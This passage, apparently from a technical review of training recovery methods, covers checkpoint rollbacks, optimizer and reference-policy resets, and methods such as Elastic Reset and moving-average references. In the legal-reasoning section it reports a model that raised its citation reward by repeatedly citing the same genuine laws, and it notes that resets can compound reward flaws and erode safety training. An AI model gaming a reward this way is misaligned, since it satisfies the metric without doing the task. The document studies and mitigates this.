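Periodic resets recovered nearly all of the performance lost to BF16 and 8-bit storage and most of that lost to 4-bit storage. With 32-bit averages, the same resets did slight harm, which roughly indicates how much harm a reset does when nothing is wrong with the optimizer's state. With 8-bit storage, clearing only $v$ worked slightly better than clearing both $v$ and $m$ (3.212 against 3.223 in a related test), another sign that $v$, the slower average, is the one worth resetting.

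The best interval between resets was about 1,000 updates for BF16, 300 for 8-bit and 200 for 4-bit storage. Many of the reinforcement learning runs in earlier sections last only a few hundred updates, so with BF16 averages they could end before a periodic reset was due. Mukherjee and colleagues stored their averages in 32 bits, where rounding gives no reason to reset. The only remaining reason to clear the averages is damage from particular gradients, and an engineer who saved the optimizer state before that damage can restore it instead of starting from zero.

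## Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

A saved optimizer state helps only if it comes from before the damage, and only if the resumed run doesn't repeat the updates that caused it. Engineers therefore have to set an alarm, choose a checkpoint, decide which parts of the state to restore, change something before resuming, and recognize when further attempts won't help. The most detailed public figures on rollbacks come from pretraining, where the text is fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning involves the same decisions, but the policy generates new samples on every attempt.

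### The alarm

The monitor for the largest *K2-Horizon* model runs every 30 minutes and checks the loss at each recent step. If ten consecutive steps all have a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2, the monitor restarts training from the last checkpoint before those steps. If five consecutive steps all have a loss above 0.95 and at least one exceeds 0.99, it only notifies the engineers. The thresholds are absolute, so the engineers must reset them if the normal loss changes.

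Waiting for ten bad steps avoids needless rollbacks. Half of the loss spikes in the first phase of pretraining lasted four steps or fewer, and one that raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step had no visible lasting effect. At step 84,114, however, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high 433 steps after the spike began. The run then resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same point normally.

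The size of the gradient helped predict these spikes only in the last ten steps before them, when a rise of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of a spike. Such a late rise may already be part of the spike.

A loss threshold is a poor way to detect problems in reinforcement learning, because the policy's loss doesn't measure the quality of its responses. Reward can also be misleading. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In *AutoRL*, four AI agents monitor different signals: the optimization statistics, the sampled responses and their rewards, scores on a fixed test, and the speed of the run. Fixed rules cover clear cases, such as undefined numbers in the calculation or a set number of evaluations without a new best score. In ambiguous cases, the agents compare signals,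 for instance to judge whether falling entropy is a collapse or ordinary convergence.

### Why an exact replay repeats the failure

Given the same weights, optimizer state, data, random numbers and settings, training software that fixes the order of its additions produces the same updates every time. *AutoRL* expresses this by dividing a run into its weights $\theta$, its other saved state $z$ (such as the optimizer's averages and the position in the data) and its configuration $c$. With $\delta$ as a change to the configuration and $b$ as the chosen checkpoint, the two ways to intervene are

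$$\text{change in place: } (\theta,\ z,\ c \oplus \delta), \qquad \text{rollback: } (\theta_b,\ z_b,\ c \oplus \delta)$$

If $\delta$ is empty and $z_b$ includes every random state, the rollback just runs the failed stretch again.

Large training systems rarely repeat a run exactly, because rounding varies slightly between attempts. These small differences did little to prevent the spike near step 199,555 of the *K2-Horizon* run. Of the six attempts that restarted from step 199,500 and got that far, five spiked again. After a deeper rollback to step 196,000, four later resumes from step 199,500 passed the same point without a spike. Those four presumably used the new checkpoint that the replay from step 196,000 had saved at step 199,500. If so, the text in the batches near the spike was not enough to cause it, and the model's state when it reached them also mattered.

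Spikes then returned near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. After the last of these, the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and it recovered only after a rollback to step 200,000. If each attempt had an independent one-in-six chance of success, as the first episode might suggest, the probability of forty failures in a row would be about 0.07%. Some attempts may have stopped for other reasons, but the checkpoint itself was probably already close to failure.

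A short retry is still reasonable at first because it takes few steps. In the first episode, each attempt needed about 40 steps to reach the trouble, compared with about 3,540 from step 196,000. Even if only one attempt in six succeeded, the short retries would take 240 steps on average. In the second episode, each attempt needed only about 20 steps, but forty attempts add up to 800, more than the 520 steps from the deeper checkpoint. A simple rule is to stop retrying once the attempts have taken as long as the deeper rollback would. If that rollback then works, the total is at most about twice what the better choice would have taken. These totals should include the time needed to reload the model, which may account for most of the time on large systems.

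The *K2-Horizon* monitor has no limit on repeated attempts. The developers omitted one so that several failures in a row at one step would draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint, which works only if an engineer is watching.

In reinforcement learning, changing the random numbers used for sampling is enough to put a resumed run on a different path, because the policy generates different responses in the first step and this changes every later update. An engineer who restores the random states with the checkpoint has to replace them to get different samples. New samples can rescue a run that failed because of an unlucky batch. They are unlikely to help if the learning rate is too high or the reward is faulty, since most continuations will then fail in the same way.

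### How far back to go

Every *K2-Horizon* model was rolled back at least once to a checkpoint earlier than its latest one. The table covers pretraining, except for the last row, which covers the largest model's later training on longer texts.

| Model and stage | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
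| 7 billion | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |
| 375 billion, longer texts | 3 | 5.3 | 1,249 |

The frequency and depth of rollbacks do not follow model size. The 7-billion-parameter model had more rollbacks in pretraining than the largest model, which had 40, and its deepest one discarded about 440 billion tokens, or 2% of the run. Shallower rollbacks might sometimes have worked, but the developers did not test the alternatives systematically.

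In reinforcement learning, engineers should search for a sound checkpoint by working back from the earliest warning sign. In the search agent that Deng and colleagues trained, correct responses began to lose probability at about step 60, but the reward kept rising until about step 120. An engineer who noticed the falling reward at step 130 and returned to step 115 would restore a policy that had been deteriorating for about 55 steps. Returning to step 55 would discard 60 more steps of training but avoid the decline.

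Engineers can roll back only to a checkpoint that has been kept. The *K2-Horizon* system saves about every 250 steps but eventually deletes most checkpoints, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. Reinforcement learning runs are shorter and their steps are slower, so engineers can save more often. *AutoRL*'s run on programming tasks saved a checkpoint after every step.

### Removing faulty samples

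Repair is simplest when the engineer can identify the faulty data. Cui, Zhou and Zhuo (2026), in *OriGent*, trained a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to fix bugs in hardware designs. Each GRPO update used 64 groups of eight attempts. Occasionally the sampling program produced undefined scores and began choosing tokens uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, each random token has a log-probability of about −12.4, so a long run of tokens at exactly that value reveals the fault.

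The fault affected a few responses at steps 5, 8, 40 and 44, where the gap between the two programs' probabilities jumped. The run continued through all four steps without a rollback. When the fault returned in four groups at step 51, Cui and colleagues dropped those groups and reran the step from the checkpoint at step 50. Step 51 was the last of the run, so no later updates could have repaired any damage. They also added a filter to their released code that discards any group containing at least 64 consecutive tokens with uniform probabilities.

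The rollback discarded only one update, but each update in this run took about 7.2 hours (368.6 hours for 51 updates), and sampling accounted for 85% of that time. An engineer who can keep the good samples therefore saves most of the time needed to repeat an update. This repair requires knowing which samples are bad, and when a collapse builds up over a hundred updates, there is no short list of bad samples to remove.

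### Changing the settings or the tasks

*AutoRL*'s longest experiment needed broader changes. The agents supervised a mixture-of-experts model for 14.7 days as it trained on programming tasks using 224 GPUs. The run failed 11 times: seven times from undefined numerical values, three from machine crashes or communication failures, and once from a repair the agents had made.

After repeated numerical failures, the agents changed several settings before resuming:

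| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Limits on the logarithm of the probability ratio | −13 to 5 | −5 to 3 |
| Limit on spikes in the probability ratio | Not reported | 5 |
| Sums in the mixture-of-experts layers | Lower precision | 32-bit |

The new logarithmic limits keep the ratio between about 0.007 and 20, whereas the old ones allowed values up to 148. The agents also switched another part of the calculation to 32 bits, which stopped the run because two number formats no longer matched. They undid that change, kept the others and resumed from the step 22 checkpoint, which several attempts shared.

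The model solved 52.29% of the test tasks at the start, 65.13% at step 55 and 63.20% at step 75. Another numerical failure occurred near step 43, so the new settings did not fully fix the problem. Restored checkpoints preserved useful learning across the failures. But the agents changed several settings at once, and no parallel run resumed with the old ones, so it is unclear which change helped. A new set of samples could also have gotten the run past some of the failures.

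Changing the training tasks is another option. After the smallest model's entropy collapsed under the mathematics recipe for reinforcement learning, *K2-Horizon* replaced the single long stage with four shorter ones that alternated between mathematics and programming.

Verma's series of runs shows why it helps to keep such changes separate. The first version of a search agent lost its entropy. The second and third overcorrected, and entropy exploded. The fourth raised only the upper clipping limit, which was not enough by itself. The fifth used Clip-Cov, a method that removes the gradient from a small share of the tokens that do most to reduce entropy. Entropy still oscillated, but less widely. Had the fourth version also included Clip-Cov, a success would not have shown whether the higher limit was enough on its own. With only one run per version, the differences could still be due to chance,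 so the strongest comparison changes one thing at a time and repeats each version with several random seeds.

### Returning to the best score

Some systems roll back when progress stops, even if training has not collapsed. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO to analyse Chinese legal cases. The main reward measured the quality of the final answers. Six auxiliary rewards covered aspects such as formatting, style and whether the cited laws exist, and only one was active at a time.

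The system tests the policy every 100 steps on a development set, a collection of cases kept apart from both training and final testing. It retires the active auxiliary reward when the best score so far has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests:

$$B_\tau - B_{\tau-4} < 0.0005$$

$B_\tau$ is the best development score since that reward became active, up to test $\tau$. Suppose the scores at tests 0 to 6 are 0.7600, 0.7640, 0.7660, 0.7655, 0.7662, 0.7650 and 0.7641. At test 6, the best score so far is 0.7662, only 0.0002 above the best at test 2. The system then returns to the checkpoint from test 4, which is 200 steps back, and activates the next reward.

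Rolling back restores the weights, the optimizer state, the learning-rate schedule and the step counter, but not the choice of active reward, so the new attempt always differs from the one it replaces. After the last auxiliary reward, training continues with the main reward alone and stops if that also brings no further improvement.

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of this system separately. All the versions in the table started from the same supervised model.

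| Reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| All rewards active throughout | 0.7671 |
| Main reward only | 0.7684 |
| Auxiliary rewards in turn, without rollback | 0.7718 |
| Auxiliary rewards in turn, with rollback | 0.7786 |

Rollback added 0.0068, more than half of the total gain from reinforcement learning. The comparison is the most direct test of rollback among these systems, but the effect is small. In another experiment, which skipped the supervised stage, changing only the order of the auxiliary rewards produced scores from 0.6671 to 0.6735, a range of 0.0064. It would take repeated runs to tell the benefit of rollback from ordinary variation. The method can also run up to 5,400 updates to keep 3,000, so part of the gain may come from more training and more chances to find a high-scoring checkpoint.

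A separate experiment tested whether the system limits how much a model exploits a reward. The auxiliary reward was the share of cited laws that were genuine. With that reward active throughout, ordinary GRPO raised the share from 0.542 to 0.934, but mostly by citing the same genuine laws repeatedly. Citations per response rose from 3.18 to 12.46, while the score for applying the right law barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. With retirement and rollback, the model made 4.27 citations per response and scored 0.681 on applying the law. A numerical alarm would not have detected the repeated citations if the loss and gradients looked normal. The experiment combined retirement with rollback, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

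Choosing the checkpoint with the best score also depends on a reliable test. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500 samples. On a small development set, a checkpoint may score highest by chance, which biases the choice of policies to keep.

### Restoring the optimizer state or only the weights

When a checkpoint comes from well before the damage, restoring the saved optimizer state together with the weights is the sensible default. The optimizer's averages then match the gradients the model was producing at that point, and the run avoids the enlarged first steps that follow a full reset. *AutoRL* and Hu and colleagues both restore this state. Neither tested resetting it instead, and none of the sources here directly compares the two choices after a collapse.

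A checkpoint saved shortly after a gradient spike is harder to judge, because its optimizer averages still include the spike. After 100 further updates, less than 1% of the spike's contribution remains if $\beta_2$ is 0.95, as in *K2-Horizon* and *AutoRL*'s programming run, but about 90% remains if it is 0.999, as in Cui and colleagues' run. That run lasted 51 updates, so a severe spike near the beginning could have affected the size of every later step.

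Rolling back to an older checkpoint, if one exists, removes both the optimizer's damaged averages and any damage to the weights. If there isn't one but the weights still perform well, it is reasonable to restore only the weights and use a short warmup. Engineers also have to do this when a checkpoint contains no optimizer state. The same approach applies when low-precision storage has left the averages stuck, because loading the saved averages would bring the fault back.

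The choice is less clear when the training objective changes substantially. When Hu and colleagues' system activates a new auxiliary reward, the restored averages still reflect the old objective, but the main reward stays the same, so much of the information may still be useful. The *K2-Horizon* developers discarded the averages when they changed the pretraining text. Rollbacks then became about a third as frequent, but the new text and the later stage of training could explain that as easily as the fresh optimizer.

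With PPO, rolling back also requires a decision about the critic. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reported that the critic's loss rose before or during a collapse. A rising loss can contribute to a collapse, because bad predictions produce bad advantages, or result from one, because a collapsing policy earns rewards that the critic has not learned to predict. The paper also reported that restarting led to a higher reward but did not prevent later collapses, which suggests that a restart can remove accumulated error without removing its source. After a rollback, the critic from the same checkpoint is normally the best match for the restored policy. A new critic makes more sense if the old one was already inaccurate, but it needs some training before the policy resumes learning.

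### Repairing a run without going back, and giving up

An early repair can make a rollback unnecessary. In another *AutoRL* experiment, mathematics training began with a faulty answer checker and no KL penalty. In a run left unchanged, accuracy fell from the starting model's 65.53% to 56.05% by step 64. In the supervised run, the agents corrected the checker four times, introduced a KL coefficient of 0.001 at step 22 and raised it to 0.01 at step 27. Accuracy reached 73.16% at step 64 without a return to an earlier checkpoint.

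Changing a run without rolling back also saves computing time. *AutoRL* compared its system with a single general-purpose coding agent on a 4-billion-parameter model, giving each 273 training steps. The general agent rolled back four times and spent 122 steps repeating parts of the run. *AutoRL*'s agents withdrew four of their 20 changes without rolling back.

| Supervisor | Distinct steps reached | Highest accuracy (%) |
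|---|---|---|
| General agent with GPT-6.1 | 151 | 32.11 |
| *AutoRL* with GLM-5.2 | 193 | 32.89 |
| *AutoRL* with GPT-6.1 | 273 | 41.58 |

The saved steps alone cannot account for the difference in accuracy. With GLM-5.2, *AutoRL* covered 42 more distinct steps than the general agent but gained less than one percentage point. The better supervisor also found and corrected more errors in the answer checker and the reference answers. Reverting a setting while keeping the current weights does not undo what the policy learned under that setting. This is acceptable after a few harmless updates, but a policy that has already lost its range of responses must be restored from an earlier checkpoint.

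There is reason to abandon a training recipe if the run keeps failing after rollbacks to several earlier checkpoints, with fresh samples and a plausible fix each time, or if it becomes stable but stops improving. Verma's first attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on real software bugs collapsed. The next five versions dealt with the instability, but the model still did not learn to solve the tasks. Verma concluded that bugs spanning a whole code repository were too hard for a model of that size, and switched to on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one on the weaker model's own responses.

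## Resetting the reference policy during training

The KL penalty can stop a run from improving. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty grows until the increase in penalty from moving further outweighs the gain in reward. Resetting the reference to the current policy removes the accumulated penalty. DeepSeek did this periodically when it trained the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), because thousands of training steps can take a policy far from its starting point.

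### How each reset weakens the original anchor

For a given prompt, let $\pi_0$ be the original reference and $r(y)$ the reward for response $y$. The policy maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi_0$. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_1(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

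$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)$$

The first term on the right is constant, and the second is at most zero and equals zero when $\pi = \pi_1$. So $\pi_1$ is already the best policy under this penalty.

Now make $\pi_1$ the reference and train again. The best policy becomes proportional to $\pi_1 e^{r/\beta}$, and therefore to $\pi_0 e^{2r/\beta}$. After $n$ such phases,

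$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{n r(y)/\beta}$$

A single phase with the original reference and a coefficient of $\beta/n$ would have produced the same policy. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the original model answers correctly 10% of the time. Each phase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e$, or about 2.72.

| Completed phases | Equivalent coefficient | Correct answers | KL from the reference used in that phase | KL from the original |
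|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Without resets, this run would stay at 23% however long it trained. But with resets, an engineer who plots only the divergence from the current reference will miss most of the policy's drift. In the last two columns, that divergence never exceeds 0.12, although the policy ends 1.00 away from the original model. Measuring the full drift requires keeping a copy of the original model.

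Resets also compound errors in the reward. If a reward model gives a flawed response 1.2 and a sound one 1.0, each phase at $\beta = 1$ makes the flawed response 1.22 times as likely relative to the sound one. After 20 phases, it is 55 times as likely relative to the sound one as it was at the start. Responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so resets weaken the constraint toward the original model only where the reward conflicts with it, which can include the original model's safety training. In practice, phases usually end before they reach the exact solution, so the policy moves less than the formula predicts.

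### NVIDIA's eight runs

The best-known use of resets is in NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. NVIDIA used GRPO with a wider upper clipping limit, 16 responses per prompt and $\beta = 0.0001$. The engineers did a "hard reset" of both the reference policy and the optimizer when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving.

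| Run | What changed | Hard reset | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens | – | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Nothing else | Yes | Scores rose again at a fairly stable response length |
| 3 | Added instruction-following tasks | None named | Length jumped as the model repeated answers without stopping |
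| 4 and 5 | Added a penalty for responses that do not end properly | None named | Length fell modestly, and scores levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Raised the responses per prompt to 32 | Two | Scores and response length both rose |
| 8 | Raised the limit to about 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 responses | None named | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

Run 2 is the most informative because it kept the settings of Run 1. When NVIDIA extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, whereas Run 2, with a hard reset, kept improving. However, if Run 2 started from a checkpoint before that drop, it combined a rollback with a reset. The resets in Runs 6 and 7 followed a plateau and coincided with a doubling of the samples per prompt, which alone could have raised the scores.

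The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% in logic puzzles. In the detailed evaluation, three of these gains are slightly higher, at 15.7% for mathematics, 25.9% for science and 22.0% for instruction following. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put answers in the wrong kind of brackets even on easy problems.

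NVIDIA's ablations don't separate the effects of resetting the reference policy and resetting the optimizer, because no run reset only one of them. The ablations varied the sampling temperature, clipping limits, prompt filtering and treatment of entropy.

The small $\beta$ makes this gap more serious. At 0.0001, one exact phase would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10{,}000}$, so the original reference put practically no limit on the best achievable policy. The ceiling in the worked example therefore cannot explain NVIDIA's plateaus. NVIDIA's explanation is that the KL term comes to dominate the loss and shrinks the useful updates. The usual estimate of the divergence, $u - \log u - 1$, could cause this. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a ten-thousandth of the reference's probability, $u$ is 10,000 and the weighted penalty is about 1, as large as a typical advantage.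 Such tokens are rare, but a few of them could distort a batch. This is a conjecture, and the results would also fit an optimizer reset that corrected badly sized updates. The question could be settled by continuing training from one checkpoint four times, resetting neither the reference nor the optimizer, only the reference, only the optimizer, or both.

### Coverage collapse

There is also a theoretical reason to reset the reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study how training changes a policy's chance of producing the best response. They measure it by response coverage:

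$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

$C_\pi$ is the average number of samples needed to draw a best response, so lower is better. If the policy gives the best responses a probability of 10% on every prompt, $C_\pi$ is 10.

Coverage can get worse while the average reward rises. Suppose the best response earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 10%, a nearly-as-good response earns 0.9 and has a probability of 60%, and thousands of worthless responses share the remaining 30%. The average reward is 0.64. REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, raises a response's raw score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.036 for the best response and 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.64) = 0.156 for the second best. After one step with a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward rises to 0.645, but the best response's probability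 falls to 9.9% because the second-best response's raw score rose more.

In the exact solution of a KL-regularized phase, however, the response with the highest reward cannot lose probability, because $e^{r/\beta}$ depends only on the reward. With $\beta = 1$, the best response in this example would rise from 10% to 13%.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage under REINFORCE can be extreme. They construct a problem with one prompt in which the original model has a coverage of at most 6. For the policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward and stay there, it must first pass through a point where

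$$C_{\pi_t} = e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})}, \qquad \text{and this takes} \quad T = \Omega\!\left(\frac{C_{\pi_t}}{\eta\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right) \text{ steps}$$

with $\eta$ as the learning rate. The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constants" and $\Omega$ means "at least, up to constants". The best response becomes exponentially rare, the gradient almost vanishes, and the reward stays on a long plateau. Drawing a handful of samples from the original model and keeping the best would have solved the same problem.

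The result holds with exact gradients, a separate adjustable score for each response and any learning rate up to 1/5, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses causes the failure. It also holds for any strength of KL penalty towards the original model. The penalty has to be very weak for the policy to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after coverage has collapsed.

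Resets remove this conflict because each phase can use a strong penalty and aim for a small improvement. Suppose training consists of $T$ phases, each starting with a reset, and every phase ends close to its exact solution. The final policy then satisfies

$$J^\star - J(\pi_T) \le \frac{\beta \ln(2C_0)}{T}$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $J^\star$ its highest possible value and $C_0$ the original model's coverage. On most prompts, every policy along the way also keeps at least half of the original probability of a best response. With $C_0 = 6$, $\beta = 1$ and 100 phases, the final policy is within 0.025 of the best reward.

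Here, "close" means that the KL divergence between each phase's result and the exact solution is at most $1/(64\, C_0 T^2 \ln(eT))$, which is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ in this example, and "most prompts" means at least 79%. To show that gradient steps can meet this strict condition, Huang, Jiang and colleagues also assume that the policy adjusts weights on fixed features of whole responses and that the reward is a linear function of the same features. Under these assumptions, a version of PPO without clipping needs a number of steps that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of exponentially. Real language models, however, also change their features during training and write responses token by token.

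The lower bound describes a problem built to be hard, so it does not establish how often ordinary runs lose coverage this way. The guarantee also relies on many resets and a penalty on about the same scale as the reward, whereas NVIDIA used a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 and named only three resets. The theory gives a good reason to try frequent resets with a strong penalty, but it does not explain why NVIDIA's runs recovered.

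If the reference is reset to the current policy before every batch, it is the model that generated the samples, so the KL penalty becomes the "policy drift" penalty that stabilized GRPO in the *CPGD* experiments. That result fits the theory's prediction that staying close to a recent policy can stabilize training.

### Experiments that vary the reference

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a single reference reset with several penalties. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its accuracy on AIME 2024 began to fall while the training reward was still rising. They then returned to the best checkpoint, at step 140, made it the reference and continued training.

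After a single reset to a newer reference policy, penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall in accuracy. A coefficient of 1 prevented the fall but also stopped further improvement. Keeping the original base model as the reference did worse than resetting it, and accuracy fell rapidly.

Their own method instead adds one correct response from the reference policy to every group and drops the KL penalty. The importance ratio then compares mixtures of the trained policy and the reference. Starting from the step-140 checkpoint, 200 more steps raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.1% to 43.0%. Replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher peak accuracy than keeping it fixed, and the published algorithm changes nothing else at those points. This is the closest available test of a reference reset without an optimizer reset. But the reference here supplies training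 examples rather than a penalty, so the benefit may come from fresher examples and may not carry over to runs like NVIDIA's.

The same method also improved a model that had already deteriorated by step 200. That run still ended well below the one started from step 140, so resetting the reference policy did not make up for starting from a damaged policy.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially without reference resets when training gradually moved a model's reasoning into another language. The comparison also removed the KL penalty, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

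### Elastic Reset: moving the policy back

Another kind of reset leaves the reference alone and moves the policy. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a running average $\bar\theta$ of the policy's weights $\theta$. It starts at the original weights $\theta_0$ and follows the policy during training:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

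At fixed intervals, the method makes two replacements in order:

$$\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \bar\theta \leftarrow \theta_0$$

Elastic Reset repeatedly resets the policy to an average of its past weights, then resets that average to the original model. With PPO, it does not reset the critic, which helps the policy regain its reward quickly. Elastic Reset brings the policy closer to the original model, whereas resetting the reference policy lets it move further away.

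Noukhovitch and colleagues first tested Elastic Reset on two translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German, trained to translate French into German through English. The reward depended only on the German, so the English could degrade. They scored the English and the German with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, over five random seeds. Elastic Reset made two resets in 50,000 updates.

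| Method | German (task) | English (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| French-to-English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| REINFORCE with continued supervised training | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| REINFORCE with Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept the English as good as the frozen model's and scored only 0.3 points below the best German result. The KL penalty prevented very little of the damage.

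The second test trained GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, to complete film reviews from the IMDB website with positive sentiment. Drift was measured by perplexity on real reviews, where lower values mean less drift. The original model had a sentiment score of 0.489 and a perplexity of 32.45. PPO reached 0.596 and 33.45, and Elastic Reset reached 0.611 and 33.32. The final differences between the two methods are within the reported errors of about 0.02 for sentiment and 0.2 to 0.4 for perplexity. The stronger evidence for Elastic Reset is that it drifted less at each level of reward over the whole run. It did so with a KL coefficient of 0.001, compared with PPO's 0.1, and it matched PPO's best result even with no KL penalty.

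In the ablation on IMDB, the full method, which uses both replacements, beat two alternatives. Returning the policy to the average without ever resetting the average was the better alternative at low rewards, while returning the policy straight to the original model was better at high rewards.

In that comparison, about 22,000 policy updates separated the resets, and $\alpha$ was 0.995. If the average moved after every update, it would reflect only the last few hundred policies by the next reset, and its starting point would not matter. Since the second replacement did make a difference, the average probably moved much less often. Anyone copying the method should check how far the average lags behind the policy instead of relying on the published coefficient.

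Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer technical questions. PPO lowered its score on a programming test from 11.0% to 7.8%, while Elastic Reset kept it at 11.0% and reached a slightly higher reward. In all these tests, they chose the interval between resets by hand, based on when the model seemed to be overfitting.

### A reference that moves continuously

A moving-average reference changes in small steps instead of occasional jumps. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update the reference's weights with the same averaging formula that Elastic Reset uses, but they never reset the policy. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards this trailing copy of itself.

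A simplified version of their analysis shows why this avoids a standstill. Consider one direction in the space of weights, with a constant reward gradient $g$. Let $\ell$ be the policy's lead over the reference and $f$ the curvature of the KL divergence in that direction, so that the penalty's gradient is $\beta f \ell$. With a learning rate $\eta$, each plain gradient step moves the policy by

$$\eta\,(g - \beta f \ell)$$

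With a fixed reference, the lead grows until $\beta f \ell$ equals $g$, and the policy stops. With a moving average, the reference follows, and the lead settles at

$$\ell = \frac{\eta g}{1-\alpha+\eta\beta f}$$

Substituting this back shows that the policy keeps moving at a fraction $(1-\alpha)/(1-\alpha+\eta\beta f)$ of its unpenalized speed. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\eta\beta f = 0.01$, it moves at half speed. The penalty still limits how fast the policy changes, but no longer limits how far it can go, so the original anchor eventually disappears, as it does with repeated resets.

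The lead is stable only if $\eta\beta f < 1 + \alpha$ in the direction of greatest curvature. Above that limit, the policy overshoots the reference by more each time. The calculation assumes that the gradient and the curvature change very slowly.

In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter search agent, replacing GRPO's fixed reference with a moving average raised mean accuracy on seven question-answering datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Estimating the KL divergence more precisely, from the probabilities of many possible tokens instead of only the sampled one, raised it further to about 42%, a larger gain than the moving reference gave. WARP, an earlier method that also has a moving-average reference but penalizes the divergence of whole responses, scored only 10.6%. On mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with Zhang and Ba's method.

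The best setting was $\alpha = 0.99$ with an update every ten steps, which gives the reference a memory of roughly 1,000 steps. Zhang and Ba also found that full fine-tuning collapsed without a small KL penalty.

Zhang and Ba's analysis of KL estimates casts doubt on one explanation in *ARMOR*. Huang, Wu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty failed because it penalizes the policy for giving responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, but not for abandoning likely ones. That is true of the divergence they intended to use. But their main experiments used the estimate $u - \log u - 1$, whose gradient follows the opposite divergence and does penalize abandoning likely responses. A second estimate with the intended gradient gave similar results, so the direction of the divergence is unlikely to be the main reason the penalty failed.

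### A long run with no reference policy

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA started from for 4,380 steps, without changing any settings during the run. They used GRPO with $\beta = 0$, eight responses per prompt, a slightly wider upper clipping limit and a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The reward rose throughout, and entropy stayed between about 1.0 and 1.6 late in training.

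The final model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks. ProRL-V2, a later NVIDIA model trained in nine stages with reference resets, averaged 53.1%. He and colleagues estimate that it used about twice as many training tokens. The settings used for the first model also worked for 3,440 steps on another model, which reached 64.3%.

These runs show that a policy can improve for thousands of steps without resets. Resets may still be useful when a run has a KL penalty, since He and colleagues did not test them and their recipe differs from NVIDIA's in many other ways. It uses half the learning rate, a longer response limit from the start and only mathematics problems, whereas NVIDIA trained on five kinds of task. Training only on mathematics could explain the small difference in average scores.

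The stability of these runs also seems to conflict with the finding that training collapses without a small KL penalty. NVIDIA's ablation suggests a partial explanation, because a wider upper clipping limit reduced the loss of entropy even without a penalty. But Zhang and Ba's baseline had that wider limit too, so the learning rate, the tasks or the starting model must also matter.

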